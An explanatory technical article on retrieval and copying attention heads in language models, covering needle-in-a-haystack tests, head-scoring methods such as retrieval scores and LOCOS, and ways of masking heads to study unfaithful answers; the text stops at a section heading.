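# Retrieval and copying heads in language models: how switching them off produces answers unfaithful to a source document

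## Unfaithful answers and the parts of a model that copy from a document

Retrieval heads and copying heads are small parts of a large language model that carry words from a supplied text into the model's answer. They are types of attention head, and a model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads. Researchers study them because switching them off leaves the model's answers fluent but no longer faithful to the text. Language models also depart from their sources with nothing switched off, for instance when they summarise an article and get a detail wrong. Researchers don't yet know how far the two failures share a cause.

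In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a long text on unrelated matters and inserted a statement that named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They then asked LLaMA 2 7B 80K, an open-weight model adapted to long inputs, for the best thing to do in San Francisco, and it found the statement. When they masked the model's top retrieval heads, removing those heads' contribution during the run, it recommended going to the beach. In another example, the masked model suggested the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking randomly chosen other heads left the answer intact, and masking only some of the retrieval heads produced a partial answer that mentioned the sandwich but not the park.

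### What counts as an unfaithful answer

The beach is a reasonable suggestion for a visitor to San Francisco, but it is wrong here because the question was about the document. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure contextual hallucination, in which the model produces an inaccurate output even though the input contains the correct facts. The output either contradicts the source text or makes a claim the text does not support. If the document had not contained the sentence about Dolores Park, a confident answer about the beach would still be a fault, but no component could have copied the right answer from the document.

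When a model answers without a source document, its errors can be checked only against facts about the world. Recent taxonomies call these errors factuality hallucinations and distinguish them from faithfulness hallucinations. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) classes a wrong count of the countries that use the euro as a factuality hallucination, and a departure from a retrieved news report as a faithfulness hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example of a faithfulness hallucination, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the regulator rejected it.

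An answer can be true but unfaithful to the source document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a text that says Google was founded in 2001 and a model that answers 1998, the correct year. Anyone running a masking experiment therefore has to score answers against the document, because checking them against real-world facts would count some unfaithful answers as successes.

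The Google case also suggests that unfaithful answers might come from parametric knowledge, such as the date 1998, which the model learned in training and stores in its weights. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes the conflict between such knowledge and the supplied evidence as a particular problem for summarisation and document-based question answering. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an answer as inconsistent with its context when the model relies on its own knowledge and disregards or contradicts the text. That definition is too narrow here, because a model can also copy from the wrong paragraph, as Wu and colleagues observed. It seems better to define the failure by its outcome and investigate the cause separately.

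Terms vary between papers. The older pair, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", only partly overlaps with the newer one, so readers comparing results need to check which definition each paper used for scoring.

Unfaithful answers were common in the generation of models that much of this research used. Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied passages. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries. These rates don't reliably indicate how current systems perform.

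### From text to next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so an unfaithful answer starts at a particular token. After "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", the intact model gives "eat" the highest probability, while the masked model gives "go" or "visit" a higher probability than "eat".

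Most later work on heads uses the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A typical layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP layer (called an FFN in some papers), which processes each token's vector separately.

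Only the heads move information from one token to another. At the current token $i$, a head assigns each token $j$ up to and including $i$ an attention weight $A_{ij}$. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Leaving out some technical details, the head then adds to the residual stream

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. Two separate things happen in this formula. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle where the head reads, and a different pair of learned matrices, the QK circuit, produces them. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, settles what the head writes once it has read. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two can be studied apart: if two tokens attend equally to the same source token, the head has the same direct effect on the prediction at both.

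A copying head is one whose OV circuit raises the probability of whatever token the head attends to. Suppose the answer so far is "The best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a", and a head places 0.8 of its attention on "sandwich" in the hidden sentence. This attention makes "sandwich" more likely as the next token if the head's OV circuit copies, but may not otherwise. Copying is common. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree by a summary measure of the OV circuit, although they warn that no single measure captures every form of copying. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that carried over the gender, number or tense of nearby words.

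Attention weights can mislead in a second way. When a head finds no match, it often attends to a default token, commonly the first in the text. Its weight on that token may be close to one even though the head moves almost no information from it.

Researchers tend to treat the MLP layers as the model's store of knowledge. Wu and colleagues adopt this view and treat the attention layers as the place where algorithms run, though this is more a working assumption than an established fact. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success in understanding them, and noted that these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. This view would explain the Golden Gate Bridge answer, because masking the heads stops the model from retrieving the hidden sentence, while whatever the MLP layers store about San Francisco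 can still shape the prediction.

Every component adds to the same vector, so researchers can calculate what the model would predict partway through a run. Normally, the model multiplies the final state of the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier state, so that $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U x^{(\ell)})$ is a probability distribution over words as of layer $\ell$. It can show at which layer "eat" overtakes "go", or how much one head's output adds to the score of "sandwich". These results are approximate, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method failed to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, partly because a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths.

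### Induction heads

The idea that particular heads look things up grew out of work on very small models. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with only two attention layers and no MLP layers, and found that some second-layer heads, which they named induction heads, continue patterns from earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to the word that followed the first "cat" and raises the probability of "sat". It can find that word because a first-layer head has already written into each token some information about the token before it. Induction heads work even on sequences of random tokens, so they cannot be relying on learned facts about which words usually go together.

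Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads in a way that fits models of any size. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output raises that token's logit. They proposed that such heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as a text goes on. For small attention-only models, they had strong causal evidence from knocking heads out. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was correlational, as they acknowledged. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal evidence somewhat by setting the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. The accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance.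 A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

Wu and colleagues were inspired by induction heads and by CopyNet, an older recurrent-network design with a built-in copying mechanism. They reasoned that if some heads continue repeated patterns, others might copy conditionally, by finding the part of the text that bears on the question and pasting it. They define a retrieval head as one that attends to the wanted tokens in the source as the model produces them, which they measure with a score over many lookup tests. They distinguish it from an induction head by its sensitivity to what the question asks for. The San Francisco example does not separate the two very sharply, because an answer that opens by repeating the question's wording also repeats the opening of the hidden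 sentence, and an ordinary induction head could then copy the rest.

### The needle test

Wu and colleagues' lookup test is the needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. Google Cloud's *Needle In A Haystack*, a copy of his code, describes placing a random statement in a long text, asking the model to retrieve it, and repeating this at different depths and text lengths. The original haystack was a long series of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the original needle was the sentence about Dolores Park, according to Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Wu and colleagues built three sets of question, needle and haystack and ran each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths, for about 600 runs per model.

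They imposed two conditions on the needle. It had to be irrelevant to the surrounding text, so that nothing else there could supply the answer, and the model had to be unable to answer without it, which they checked by manually inspecting outputs. The second condition matters more. Suppose the needle stated that the European Union's currency is the euro. A model with every retrieval head masked would probably still answer "the euro" from its weights, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the heads do no copying. A correct answer from the intact model would also not show whether it had used the document.

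The San Francisco needle meets the condition less securely than it once did, because the sentence now appears in papers and code repositories and a newer model may have seen it in training. Real places also have associations of their own. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) includes a version of the sentence set in "Thornfield Hollow", with a nature preserve in place of Dolores Park, alongside another needle about a company called PistachioAI. Obscure or invented names like these make it easier to be sure that a right answer came from the text, but they also remove the competition between text and stored knowledge that makes cases like the Google one hard.

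### Signals and causes

Suppose an unmasked model gets the San Francisco question wrong in many runs, and one head attended very little to the hidden sentence in those runs. The head's failure may have caused the wrong answers. But earlier layers may already have produced "the beach" as the answer, so that the head no longer searched for the sentence, or a poor representation of the question may have caused both the low attention and the wrong answers. More runs of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same pattern.

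A head's attention can help predict errors whether or not the head causes them. Chuang and colleagues, for example, predict contextual hallucinations from how much each head attends to the supplied text compared with the words the model has already generated. Explaining an error, or repairing it by acting on the head, requires evidence that the head helps cause it.

Masking provides some causal evidence about what a set of heads does. The researcher removes the heads, keeps the question, the document and the rest of the model fixed, and compares the answers, so any difference comes from the removal. Repeating this with an equal number of random heads shows whether the damage depends on which heads are removed or only on how many. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of this method, treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses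 and intervention as the way to test them.

They also describe the limits of masking heads. Removing a head can push the model into internal states that never arise in normal use, so the resulting error may be an artefact of the removal. Other heads may also take over, making the missing head look less important than it normally is. And masking mostly tests whether a component is necessary. Even if the model cannot produce the sandwich without certain heads, those heads may not be sufficient to produce it, and they may not be responsible for every answer that omits it.

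The San Francisco result does not settle the last point. Wu and colleagues also examined failures without masking. When the model made something up, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the default position described above. In other failures, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. From this and the masking results, they conclude that the activity of retrieval heads explains whether a model is faithful to its input. The masking results come from an intervention, but the evidence that heads were idle during failures is observational and open to all the readings above. A third kind of failure is also conceivable, in which the heads correctly copy "2001" from the text about Google but the MLP layers outweigh them in favor of "1998".

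The masking experiments show that switching off certain heads makes a model unfaithful to its source, but they cannot show by themselves whether those heads are also responsible when the model is unfaithful with no heads switched off.

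## Finding the heads that copy from the document

To choose which heads to mask, researchers usually score every head in the model and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some scores measure where a head attends while the model does a lookup task. Another uses only the head's weights, and a newer one estimates how much a head's output raises the logit of the right answer. The resulting lists overlap only partly, so a result about "the retrieval heads" strictly applies only to the heads that the chosen score picked out.

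### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues calculate their retrieval score while a model answers a needle test. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. For each token of the answer, and for each head, they find the one input token that receives the head's largest attention weight. The head gets a hit if this token lies inside the needle and is the same token that the model is generating. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens on which head $h$ gets a hit and $k$ is the needle, then

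$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

If each word counts as one token, the needle "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day" has ten tokens. Suppose a head's largest attention weight falls on the matching word in the needle when the model produces "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", but on the first token of the input for the other seven words. The head scores 3/10, or 0.3, on this run. If it matches only "sandwich" on a second run, with the needle at another depth, it scores 0.1 on that run and averages 0.2 over the two.

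Wu and colleagues average each head's score over roughly 600 runs per model and classify it as a retrieval head if the average exceeds 0.1. They describe this as copying in at least 10% of test cases, but a head that copies one word in ten on every run also averages 0.1. Activation frequency, the share of runs in which a head gets at least one hit, helps distinguish the two cases. Twelve heads in LLaMA 2 7B 80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K were active on every run, while others were active only for particular phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". This would explain why masking some of the heads can produce an answer that mentions the sandwich but omits the park.

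According to the paper, the average score settles after a few runs, but the ranking takes longer. In LLaMA 2 7B 80K, the order of the top heads changed a lot at first and then mostly stabilised. In Mistral 7B, the procedure found the same heads with 10 needles as with 100. Someone repeating the test can therefore use only a few needles, but should keep adding runs until the ranking stabilises.

Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above the 0.1 threshold in the LLaMA, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models in the study. Another 45 to 73% scored exactly zero, and 25 to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1. LLaMA 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so 3 to 6% would be about 30 to 60 heads.

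The 2024 preprint by Wu and colleagues and the version published in 2025 both report that 3 to 6% of heads score above 0.1, but they differ on the share scoring above 0.5. The preprint puts that share at under 5%, and the published version puts it at 0.1 to 0.8%. A caption in the published version also gives a figure of about 3.2% for LLaMA 2 7B 80K, which is outside that range. This figure fits the share of heads above 0.1 much better, so the caption probably has the wrong threshold.

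The same heads recur when developers adapt a model. Wu and colleagues correlated the scores of all heads between pairs of models and found 0.84 for LLaMA 2 7B and its long-context version, 0.87 for Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral 7B v0.2 and Mixtral 8x7B. (The published text calls these both Spearman and Pearson correlations; the preprint has Pearson.) Between families, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.04. They would be near zero even if the retrieval heads in different families worked identically, because nothing in training pushes separately trained models to put the same function at, say, layer 16, head 19.

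Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, found similar stability in models that take images as well as text. They ranked heads by how much they attended to the image that a question was about. Two 8-billion-parameter models with the same language-model backbone but different vision encoders and training data had 86 of their top 100 heads in common. A new model family needs a new list, but for a fine-tuned version of a known model it seems reasonable to start from an existing list, with a quick rerun of the test as a sensible check.

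The retrieval score is simple and needs no access to the model beyond its attention weights, but it has gaps. It depends on the single largest weight, so a head that places 0.40 of its attention on "sandwich" and 0.41 on the first token gets no credit. It counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that helps the model paraphrase the source may score zero. It also measures where a head attends but not whether its output contributed to the answer.

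### Attention from the question to the evidence

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, drop the requirement for exact copying. Their score uses the attention that a head pays to the relevant passages from the tokens of the question, before the model has generated anything. For a question $q$ and the set of relevant passages $D^*$, it is

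$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \; \sum_{j \in D^*} A^{h}_{ij}$$

where $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. If a question has four tokens and a head gives the relevant passage 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 of its attention from each in turn, its score is 0.3. The final score is the average over a set of questions.

The researcher has to know which passage holds the evidence but does not need the answer, so the tasks can be realistic ones in which the model has to combine several passages or put them in its own words. Zhang and colleagues say that fewer than 100 examples can be enough. They used 70 from LongMemEval, a test of whether chat assistants can remember long conversations. Heads they found with texts of 32,000 tokens also worked on tasks with 128,000.

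Some heads may attend to a passage whatever the question is, perhaps because of where it stands in the text. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that handle several kinds of input, corrects for this by running the same context with an uninformative question and subtracting the resulting score from the original. If the head in the example above still gave the passage 0.28 of its attention with the uninformative question, its corrected score would be only 0.02. The correction takes little compute and could be added to most attention-based scores.

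On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by retrieval score. Two random sets of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share one on average, so the lists are related. The overlap rose to half for the top 64. Zhang and colleagues changed both the scoring rule and the test data, so this comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each. When they masked the two sets of 32, masking the query-focused heads hurt performance on the needle test more, even though the retrieval-score heads had been chosen using that test.

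Query-focused scoring still doesn't measure what a head writes. A head may attend to the right passage but write something other than the answer, such as the passage's topic or language.

### The copying score

A researcher can examine a head's OV circuit without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues proposed adding the model's first and last steps to the circuit. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns a token into a vector, and $W_U$ turns a vector into logits, so

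$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

is a square matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry $M_{ij}$ gives the change in the logit of token $i$ for each unit of attention that the head pays to token $j$. The diagonal entries give the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit, and a copying head tends to have large positive values there.

Elhage and colleagues summarise the matrix by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. Suppose the vocabulary had only two words, "sandwich" and "park". A head that raised the logit of "sandwich" by 2 when it attended to "sandwich", and the logit of "park" by 1 when it attended to "park", would have eigenvalues 2 and 1, and it would be a copying head. A head that raised the logit of "park" by 1 when it attended to "sandwich", and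 the logit of "sandwich" by 1 when it attended to "park", would have eigenvalues 1 and −1. The larger the proportion of positive eigenvalues, the more the head copies.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, judged that calculating the eigenvalues for every head was too expensive. They estimate them as follows:

1. Calculate the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so Sun and colleagues take a positive trace as a sign that most eigenvalues are positive.
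2. For each row, draw a disk in the complex plane. Its centre is the diagonal entry and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. By a theorem of Gershgorin, every eigenvalue lies in at least one of the disks.
3. Collect the points where the disks begin and end, and count the outliers among them. An outlier lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third.
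4. Rank the heads by number of outliers, from fewest to most, and by the absolute value of the trace, from largest to smallest. Add the two ranks to get the head's score.

This recipe has two problems. The trace reflects the size of the eigenvalues as well as their signs, so eigenvalues of 5, −1 and −1 give a positive trace although most of them are negative. More seriously, the recipe ranks heads by the absolute value of the trace. A head with a large negative trace makes the tokens it attends to less likely, which is the opposite of copying, but it ranks as high as a strong copying head. Such heads do exist, and Sun and colleagues cite work on these "copy suppression" heads and suggest that they may erase what the copying heads retrieve. Ranking by the signed trace would separate them from the copying heads.

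The approximation may also be unnecessary. $M$ is the product of a tall matrix, $W_U W_O$, and a wide one, $W_V W_E$, and multiplying them in the opposite order gives a much smaller matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. In LLaMA 2 7B the smaller matrix is 128 by 128, and a computer can find its eigenvalues exactly in a fraction of a second. The second step of the recipe still needs every entry of the full matrix.

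Even an exact copying score can't identify the heads that copy from a document, because it doesn't measure where a head reads. A head that always copies the previous word of the model's own answer can score as highly as one that searches the source. The matrix also gives only the head's effect on plain token embeddings. By the middle of a large model, earlier layers have added much to the residual stream at the token "Park", and a head may affect that vector quite differently from the embedding of "Park". The copying score is most useful as a second filter, applied to heads that already attend to the document.

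### Scoring what a head writes about the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, combine a head's reading and writing in one score, called LOCOS. They developed it for questions that a model can't answer by matching words. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower. A model asked what Yuki lives next to can find the word "Yuki" and copy what follows. If asked which character has been to France, the model has to connect France with the Eiffel Tower and then produce the name.

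NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, consists of needle tests of this second kind. In the Yuki example, the name has to appear in the text because the model has no other way to know it, although Gema and colleagues describe NoLiMa's answers as possibly sharing no words with the needle. The tests are difficult because the question and the needle lack shared wording. A head may well attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the model produces "Yuki". The head can still write "Yuki" if earlier layers have already added to the token "Tower" the information that the sentence is about her.

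Such a head gets a retrieval score of zero, because "Tower" and "Yuki" are different words. Gema and colleagues found that the highest retrieval score of any head fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, and they attribute the fall to the scoring rule. Part of the fall may come from the length of NoLiMa's answers, which have only two to five tokens. If the score is divided by the number of tokens in the whole needle, as in Wu and colleagues' formula, a head that copies both tokens of a two-token answer from a 12-token needle scores only 0.17.

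LOCOS starts from the logit lens. When the model produces the answer token $y$, the head's contribution to the logit of $y$ from source token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$, $x_j$ is the vector that the head reads there, and $u_y$ is the row of $W_U$ for the answer token. The contribution is large only if the head attends to the token and also writes something that points towards the answer. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower". Head A gives it 0.30 of its attention, but its output has nothing to do with "Yuki", so $\phi$ is about zero. Head B gives it only 0.08 and has a $\phi$ of 1.3. A ranking by attention would choose head A.

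Some heads raise the logit of common words whichever tokens they attend to, so the next step is to compare the needle with the rest of the text. $\Phi^{+}$ is the sum of the contributions from the needle's $n$ tokens. $\Phi^{-}$ is the sum of the contributions from the other $N-n$ tokens, multiplied by $n/(N-n)$ to scale it to a stretch of text as long as the needle. The score for that answer token is $\Phi^{+} - \Phi^{-}$.

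Gema and colleagues give a worked example with made-up but typical numbers. A needle of 12 tokens sits in a text of 3,000. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Rescaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. The score depends heavily on the rescaling, because the rest of the text contributes over ten times as much as the needle. The rescaling favours heads whose contribution is concentrated in the needle. That is appropriate for a lookup test but would suit a summary less well, because a faithful summary draws on the whole document.

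The head's final score is the average over all answer tokens in the runs that the model got right. A run counts as right if its output contains more than half of the words in the correct answer. The researchers' NoLiMa runs used texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, with 10 lengths, 10 depths and three character names for each entry. They tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In these models several heads share the same value vectors, so code that calculates LOCOS must first copy the shared vectors out to each head. The researchers also recalculated each score on 1,000 random resamples of the runs to get a confidence interval. Resampling is useful for any of the scores, since heads near the cut-off can easily swap ranks.

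LOCOS has a bias towards late layers. The formula treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final logits, but later layers may transform it, so the assumption holds better for heads near the end of the model. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share values were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. A version of the test that used the tuned lens, which corrects for differences between layers, gave the same late-layer pattern in Gemma-3-27B, as did a causal test on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Still, an early head that finds the evidence for a later head to output will tend to score low. A head that attends broadly will also tend to score low when the text contains other material related to the answer, because this raises $\Phi^{-}$.

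### How far the lists agree

In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, LOCOS and the retrieval score both mostly picked out heads in late layers, but the retrieval score also picked out some in early and middle layers. Masking only the heads that LOCOS picks out would leave those earlier heads active.

LOCOS also ranks heads differently from activation patching, a causal test in which the researcher replaces part of the model's internal activity in one run with the activity from another and measures how the output changes. The two methods' top ten heads had only two in common on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues conclude that the LOCOS heads matter as a group, but that the list doesn't show which of them matter individually.

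Park and colleagues ranked the heads of four vision-language models twice. They scored reading by each head's attention to the right image, and writing by whether a small retrieval model trained on the head's output could identify the image from that output alone. Between 35 and 47 of the top 100 heads were the same in the two rankings, and masking these shared heads had the most consistent effect. This favours scores that measure both reading and writing, but the task was finding an image, so the results may not carry over to text.

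Measuring a head's output does not always work better than measuring its attention. Gema and colleagues tested a version of their score that keeps the contrast between needle and surrounding text but replaces $\phi$ with the plain attention weight. Masking the heads chosen this way did about as much damage as masking the LOCOS heads on two of the six models, less on three, and more on Gemma-3-27B when they masked 20 or 50 heads. The attention-only version is simpler to calculate and seems a reasonable fallback when a model's value vectors are hard to access.

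| Score | What it requires | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score | Attention weights during the answer | Paraphrase; what the head writes |
| Query-focused score | Attention from the question; marked evidence | What the head writes |
| Copying score | The model's weights only | Where the head reads |
| LOCOS | Attention weights, value vectors and the correct answer | Heads that act through later layers |

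Researchers also have to decide how many heads to keep, and no principle determines the number. Wu and colleagues use the 0.1 threshold, while *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) leaves the threshold for the researcher to choose. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* keeps the top 5%. Zhang and colleagues masked 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3%, but kept only 16 when they used the heads as a search tool. The choice affects how much two lists seem to agree, as the rise in overlap from the top 32 to the top 64 shows. Reporting results for several list lengths is safer than picking one.

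### Heads that change from token to token

All these scores are averages over many runs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead recorded which heads got a hit on each token of the answer, using the same test for a hit as Wu and colleagues. Their needle was a sentence giving a "magic word", a newly generated random string of characters that the model could not have seen in training.

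The set of active heads changed a great deal during an answer. The table gives figures for five models. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members across both, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no members in common.

| Model | Heads in the model | Active per token (average) | Active at least once | Similarity to the fixed top 20 | Similarity between successive tokens |
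|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list misses most of what happens. They give good evidence that the active heads change from token to token, but their similarity figures make the fixed list look worse than it is. Jaccard similarity is lower when two sets differ in size, even if one contains the other. In Llama-3.1-8B about 13 heads are active at a typical token, so even if all 13 were in the fixed top 20, the similarity would be only 0.65. The average similarity of 0.35 therefore implies that roughly 8 or 9 of the 13, about two thirds, are in the top 20. The same rough calculation gives between 63% and 73% for all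 five models.

Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with longer fixed lists. The similarity fell to 0.12 for the top 100 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the active heads are mostly a selection from a larger fixed pool, although Lin and colleagues take it as proof that they are not. A set of 13 heads all drawn from a list of 100 would have a similarity of 0.13 to that list, so a value of 0.12 implies that nearly all the active heads are in the top 100. Many of the 238 heads that were active at least once must therefore have been active only rarely.

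A short list will miss some of the heads active at any given token. If a researcher masks the top 20 and the model still answers correctly, the remaining heads may have been enough, so the result doesn't show that the model can do without retrieval heads. Lin and colleagues found that masking the heads active at each token did more damage than masking the same number from the fixed list. A list of 100 includes nearly all the active heads, but most heads on it aren't copying at any one token, and masking them may disrupt their other functions.

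The turnover matters less for some uses, such as choosing passages, where a handful of fixed heads did nearly as well as predicted ones in most of the models tested. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final hidden state. They then used either the predicted heads or five fixed heads to choose which parts of a text to show the model while it answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. With the predicted heads, the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.51 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 0.02 for three other models. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

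## Switching the heads off and choosing controls

A ranked list shows which heads appear to copy from the document, and masking those heads tests whether the model needs them. The result depends on how the researcher masks them and which other heads serve as the comparison.

### Ways to mask a head

The simplest way to switch off a head is to set its output to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) uses this method to study how a model's encoding of token positions affects its retrieval heads. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find the heads that look up a domain name or an IP address in a short record. In both papers, the code zeroes the head's output while the model runs and does not change the weights.

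Zero is not a neutral value, though, because a head usually adds something to the residual stream even when it finds nothing to copy, and the later layers learned to work with that addition. Zeroing a head can therefore produce the unusual internal states that Kadem and Zheng warn about. The model also rescales the residual stream before it calculates the logits, so removing the output of many heads makes every remaining contribution relatively larger.

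Another method replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps whatever the head adds on every input and removes what varies. Kadem and Zheng consider this method less likely to create unusual states, though still able to. If every input contained the sentence about Dolores Park, the average output would itself push the model towards "sandwich", and the masked head would still supply the answer. Even with varied inputs, the average may be an output the head never produces in normal use. For example, a head that copies strongly on a few tokens and does nothing on the rest has an average output that copies weakly on every token.

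A researcher can also change where the head reads instead of changing its output. To block attention to the document, the code removes the document's tokens from the head's choices before the softmax, which then shares all the attention among the remaining tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to "sandwich", 0.15 to the first token of the input and 0.05 to other tokens. If the code blocks only "sandwich", the first token gets 0.75 and the others share 0.25. This is close to how a head normally behaves when it finds no match, which is a point in favour of the method. But if the text contains another sentence about things to do in San Francisco, the head may attend to that sentence and copy the wrong words. The mask would then have caused an error that looks like a mistaken lookup.

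Gema and colleagues scramble a head's attention by replacing its query. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can read, and gives the most attention to the tokens whose keys match best. The replacement is the head's average query over 50 lookup runs, averaged within each run first so that long texts don't count for more. They say the head then attends about equally to every token. If so, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text would get about 0.4% of the head's attention.

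A head masked in this way still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a blend of the whole text, which heads probably seldom do in normal use. The attention may also be less even than Gema and colleagues suggest, because the weights still depend on each token's key, and a head could keep favouring the first token. Their main text describes an average query, but an appendix on the code describes setting the queries to zero, which would make the attention exactly even. They call the method mean ablation, a name that other researchers use for averaging the output. Anyone who wants to reproduce a masking result should therefore check the code. Wu and colleagues do not state in their 2024 preprint how they masked heads.

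Kadir and colleagues also replaced a head's output with its output from a different prompt. Both prompts gave the same record, but one asked for the website's IP address and the other asked for its category. Replacing a head's output in the IP prompt with its output from the category prompt removes only what depends on the question, and the replacement is an output the head really produces. They also inserted the output from the IP prompt into the category prompt and measured whether the IP address became more probable. Unlike ordinary masking, this tests whether a head can cause the lookup.

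Whatever the method, the researcher must choose which tokens to apply it to. Kadir and colleagues zeroed outputs at every token, because a head can affect the answer indirectly by writing to an earlier token that a later layer reads. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, masked heads only at the last token before the answer. Masking at every token also removes anything the head contributed while the model was reading the document, so the effect is larger and harder to attribute to the lookup.

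In some models, groups of heads share key and value vectors, with seven heads per group in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing these vectors alters every head in the group, so code that switches off a single head should change that head's query or output.

### The order of work

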